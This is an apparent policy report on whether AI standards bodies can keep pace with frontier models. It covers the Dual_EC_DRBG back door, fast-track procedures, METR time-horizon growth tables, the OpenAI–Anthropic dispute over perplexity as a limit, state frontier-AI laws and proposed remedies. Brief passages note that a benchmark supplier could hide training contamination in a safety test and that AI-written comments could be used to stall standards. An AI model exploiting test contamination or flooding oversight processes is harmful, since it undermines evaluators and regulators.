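There is no public proof that the NSA knew d. The suspicion rests on the unexplained points and on the leaked documents, which described efforts to influence encryption standards. But NIST did not withdraw the method for six years after a public demonstration that the back door was possible.

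Dual_EC_DRBG would have scored respectably on days, comments and votes. Outsiders read the draft and found real problems, but NIST handled their objections poorly because it depended on the NSA's expertise and had nobody independent who could overrule the NSA. In 2014 NIST's own advisory committee recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

An AI standard could contain a similar hidden choice. A company that supplies the benchmark questions for a safety test may know which ones its own model saw in training. Requiring the company to explain where the questions came from might reveal this, but a longer comment period would not.

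### Checks that disappear and checks that move

Fast routes treat the checks they skip in different ways:

| Fast route | Checks removed | Checks moved |
|---|---|---|
| Small drafting group in JTC 21 | Working group's agreement on the wording | Wider criticism, to the enquiry |
| Publication straight after a positive enquiry | Formal vote | Answers to comments, to the next edition |
| Old ISO/IEC fast track | Committee's own drafting rounds | Most comments, to one vote and one meeting |
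| TC260's technical document | Open call for drafters | Longer consultation, to the later national standard |
| NIST's Zero Drafts | None | Some public comment, to before the formal process |
| European adoption of a finished ISO/IEC text | None | None; countries have already voted on it once |

NIST's AI 600-1 does not fit the table, because NIST's normal procedure has no vote to skip.

Skipping the formal vote does less harm than leaving comments unanswered. In the formal vote, countries can only accept or refuse the text, and they have already had one chance to refuse it at the enquiry. Answering comments improves the text. When CEN and CENELEC defer the comments, countries still vote, but they approve a text with known faults.

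Checking a text after publication is also less effective than checking it before, because people have already built on it. The pass marks in TC260's first document did not change during a longer consultation, and Microsoft's customers already had millions of files in the format the committee was correcting. The effect would be stronger under the AI Act, because a company that follows a cited standard gains a legal advantage it will not want to lose.

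Under the October package, JTC 21 is to start on the next version immediately after publication, but the package sets no date for finishing it. A deadline would commit JTC 21 to giving the postponed answers by a set date. The Commission could also treat a standard published this way as it treated EN 18031, citing it but withholding the presumption of conformity from clauses with serious comments still unanswered.

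## Standards timelines against the pace of frontier AI

The leading AI companies now release a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, every two or three months. A typical SC 42 project takes 40 months, and even TC260 took 4½ months to finish its technical document on generative AI. How much this gap matters depends on what a standard contains, because some requirements go out of date much faster than others.

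### Growth during one project

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over the T months it takes to develop a standard. With a doubling time of six months, the measure grows about 2.8-fold during a nine-month project and 64-fold during one that takes the full 36 months ISO and IEC allow.

The best-known measure of the pace of frontier AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

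Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or about every six months. Progress has been faster recently. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which covers METR's November update, gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot.

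| Development time | Growth if doubling takes 6 months | 4 months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (NIST AI 600-1) | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 21 months (EN 18286, from project approval) | 11 times | 38 times | 145 times |
| 36 months (ISO/IEC limit) | 64 times | 512 times | About 5,100 times |
| 40 months (SC 42 median) | 102 times | 1,024 times | About 13,000 times |

The largest figures are not forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Multiplying that by 5,100 gives a task that would take one person about 30 working years, far beyond the 16 hours above which METR considered its own measurements unreliable.

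Small errors in the doubling time also have large effects. METR's estimate from its older set of tasks was 109 days instead of 89, which cuts the 36-month figure from about 5,100 to about 1,060. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Even a 10% error either way around 89 days gives a figure between 2,300 and 13,000 times over 36 months.

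### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier work, and most jobs are messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based extrapolations with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal figures cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the table overstates progress in everyday work.

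Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

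The time horizon also does not measure risk. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, and it may be no more biased than its predecessor. A committee working on bias or accuracy would need a different measure.

Other evidence does support the claim that progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best score on its index of general capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so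 outsiders can't check the estimate.

Release dates avoid most of these measurement problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, and had released GPT-6.2 by 22 November. That gap of at most 80 days is shorter than the 84 days countries get to read one draft International Standard. At one model every two and a half months, a company would release about 14 models during a 36-month project.

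Even evaluators struggle to keep up with new models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon.

### The argument that standards are too slow

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), by Faveri, Shank and colleagues, lists obsolescence among the current problems of AI governance and includes faster standards development in its plan for the standards bodies. The full argument that standards are too slow for frontier AI has four premises:

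1. Frontier models change a great deal within months.
2. Standards take years to write.
3. A standard written for one generation of models no longer fits models several generations later.
4. Nothing else can do the job of a standard in the meantime.

If all four are true, frontier models will always be ahead of the standards meant to govern them.

The release dates and capability measures leave little doubt that models change within months. Standards take years at SC 42, JTC 21 and the joint aviation committee, but NIST and TC260 each finished a text on generative AI in less than a year. Neither needed other countries to agree.

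The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a standard stops fitting later models. A test does once every new model passes it easily, but a rule that someone senior must approve a release does not. The claim that nothing else can do the job is also too strong, because the EU and several US states already use other instruments for frontier models, although these have weaknesses too.

People who accept the argument often conclude that committees should work faster. That follows only if somebody already knows what the standard should contain.

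### What goes out of date

| Content | Example | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | In use since January 2023 |
| Definition of a measure | METR's time horizon | In use since March 2025 |
| Test questions or tasks | METR's set of tasks | Extended twice, about ten months apart |
| Limit on a model's inputs | Computing power used in training | Experts propose reviews from once a year to every couple of months |
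| Pass mark for a model's outputs | TC260's 90% of answers free of listed risks | Unchanged since October 2023 |

**Management processes** last longest because they describe what people in a company do, whatever model it sells. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, for example, requires providers to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these rules reflect practice in other safety-critical industries. A provider could have followed the same rules for GPT-4 as for GPT-6.2. But a company can assign all four responsibilities and still release a dangerous model, because the rules don't limit how dangerous a model can be.

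In **test methods**, the tasks go out of date faster than the definition of what is measured. METR has kept its definition of the time horizon since March 2025, but it released a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and added longer, more open-ended tasks in November. By then, the January set was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough for it. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are also getting harder to measure. A committee that fixed its test tasks at the start of a 36-month project would probably publish a test that had become too easy for the newest models two years earlier. If it fixed only the definition and the scoring method, its text could still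 be useful.

**Numerical thresholds** can become outdated when they measure computing instead of capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind would need only an eighth of the threshold after three years, so the presumption would no longer cover it.

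*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for compute thresholds, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. One draft treaty would have governments review its threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

TC260's pass marks have lasted longer because they apply to a model's answers, not to how a company made the model. They could still become less relevant as people use more agents, because a 90% pass rate that may be good enough for a chatbot's answers is too low for an agent's bank transfers.

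### Speed or missing measurements?

A committee that could publish a limit on frontier models tomorrow would still have to choose what to measure. An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard that choice is, even for the companies with the most data.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share and use to inform safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. It works like this:

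1. The model reads some text it has not seen before and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of a word.
2. For the fragment that actually comes next, the evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the model's probability. A confident correct prediction scores close to zero.
3. The average of these scores is called the loss.
4. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

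The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard.

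Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw problems with using it as a limit:

- **It misses later training.** After pre-training, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used.
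- **Companies' scores aren't comparable.** Each company measures loss on its own private code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.
- **It could push companies the wrong way.** If a limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

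Earlier models support the point about later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly. If a committee had moved fast enough to set a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could have released nearly all of its models until late 2025 without reaching it. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful and criticises Anthropic for not naming a concrete alternative.

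Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best such models. If this also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

Neither company is a neutral judge of this measure, because a cap on loss would hold back whichever one was further ahead in pre-training. Outsiders can't tell which one that is because the scales differ.

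Standards bodies are well suited to resolving part of the disagreement. A neutral organisation could keep a secret collection of text and measure every company's models on it, using loss per character so that differences in how models split up text didn't affect the comparison. Companies would have to let it test models before release, and it would need to replace the text regularly in case some ended up in training data. Even then, nobody would know how much reinforcement learning adds to a model with a given loss, or which loss is dangerous. Voting on standards faster wouldn't answer those questions, because they need research.

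Tests for specific dangers have a similar problem. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a question can change the result. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help someone make a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. A pass mark would therefore identify safe models more reliably than dangerous ones.

Missing science holds back standards for tests and thresholds more than slow procedure does. Speed matters more for standards that people already know how to write, such as those covering who must approve a release, how to report an incident, or how an agent should identify itself to another company's systems. There, a 40-month project mostly delays things that companies could already do.

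### What governments use instead

The EU's AI Act places specific obligations on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help meet them. Independent experts began drafting the code at the end of September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025. Drafting took a little over nine months, less than a quarter of SC 42's median time.

The code was quicker partly because it did not need an enquiry and a formal vote by national members, as a European standard normally does. It also gives companies less than a standard would, since following it brings no presumption of conformity. Some of its wording needed explaining later, and the Commission's report on the four risk responsibilities came out in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. The report includes a detailed checklist for providers, of the sort a standard would normally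 contain.

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the EU would cite the first one in June 2030.

**Company frameworks under state law.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours.

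These laws avoid the delay by letting each company write its own rules. A company can revise its framework in weeks when its models change, and the public can hold it to what it published. But two companies can set different limits for the same danger, and a company can loosen a limit that its next model would exceed. The California law requires companies to explain how they use national and international standards in their frameworks, but they have little to use on the most serious risks because NIST's guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, are still a draft.

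Congress could replace these state laws with a national one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants any federal law to mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, but a state could act on a new danger without waiting for Congress.

Both Kaplan and Amodei propose placing outside evaluators in AI companies. These evaluators can report quickly. On 5 November, METR published its findings on the state of Anthropic in October 2026. They can also look at a company's newest work and choose their methods to suit it. However, the company may control what they publish, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators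 from several organisations. It also proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A standard could usefully define these three figures, since companies could otherwise calculate them differently.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

#### Revise standards more often

To revise a test as often as METR extends its tasks, about every ten months, committees would have to work much faster than SC 42, whose amendments on generative AI are still unfinished after 32 months. Companies could not keep up either, because Kilian and colleagues found that they need at least a year to implement a standard. Each edition would be out of date before most companies had finished adopting it.

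In a more practical version, the standard would define the measure and the rules for running the test, and a small expert group would update the questions. The questions would then get the least outside checking, even though they largely decide whether a model passes. Because a harmonised European standard can't cover legal requirements just by referring to another standard, JTC 21 would probably have to put the questions in the standard itself or leave them without a presumption of conformity.

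#### Publish provisional standards

TC260 and the European aviation regulator have both published provisional texts, which companies can use while the committee continues its work. But calling a text provisional doesn't make it quicker to write. SC 42's explainability specification, for example, took at least 52 months. Early choices also tend to remain in later versions, and outsiders often get less chance to object to them.

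ISO and IEC would also need shorter expiry dates. A publicly available specification can last six years, and at its recent pace METR would extend its tasks about seven times in that period. A one-year limit would make more sense for a test of frontier models. Committees would then have to keep finding experts to renew or replace these texts. Faveri and colleagues already describe companies as unsure which AI rules and standards to follow, and frequent replacements could add to that uncertainty.

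#### Let government institutes draft first

An institute with its own staff can run experiments, which a committee of part-time volunteers usually can't. For example, it could keep the secret text used to compare perplexity, or test whether a biology evaluation predicts real danger. This is the only remedy here that directly addresses the missing science.

NIST's Zero Drafts pilot shows the limits of this approach, since it has yet to produce an approved project. Government priorities can also change midway, as they did for NIST's misuse guidelines. Other countries may distrust a text written by one government, particularly on security, so the committee could reopen questions the institute had settled. Several institutes could reduce that distrust by drafting a text together, but they would need time to agree among themselves.

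#### Use AI to help with drafting

AI could do a lot of the routine work of writing standards, such as finding clauses that use the same word differently, comparing a draft with the articles of a law, or grouping duplicate comments like the many on Office Open XML. Ballots and consultations took about six and a half of the 40 months that SC 42 spent on ISO/IEC 42001. If AI had halved the rest, the project would still have taken about 23 months, long enough for a company to release nine frontier models.

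AI seems much less useful for deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are stronger at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and it is hard for a computer to check whether a safety test is good.

AI could also slow committees down. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment on a committee draft, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible ones. A company could use them to delay a standard without needing seven employees in different countries to object. Using AI to help write standards also creates a conflict of interest, because the models best able to help with a standard for frontier AI come from the companies that would have to follow it.

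#### Slow down the models

The growth formula depends only on the ratio of development time to doubling time, so halving the speed of progress has the same effect as halving the time a committee takes. With an 89-day doubling time, either change would cut the growth during a 36-month project from about 5,100 times to about 71 times.

Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety requirements. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 and that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so companies would want proof that the others had slowed down too. The OpenAI essay that described the pause named no outside organisation to check whether companies had slowed down.

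Such proof needs an agreed definition of what companies must slow down. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write one for limits on computing power in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but would give the company no reason to spend its remaining computing power on safety. They instead exempt some safety and product work, and accept that the rule will sometimes count harmless work as progress. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their research to fit the exemptions, so the definition would need careful review before anyone relied on it.
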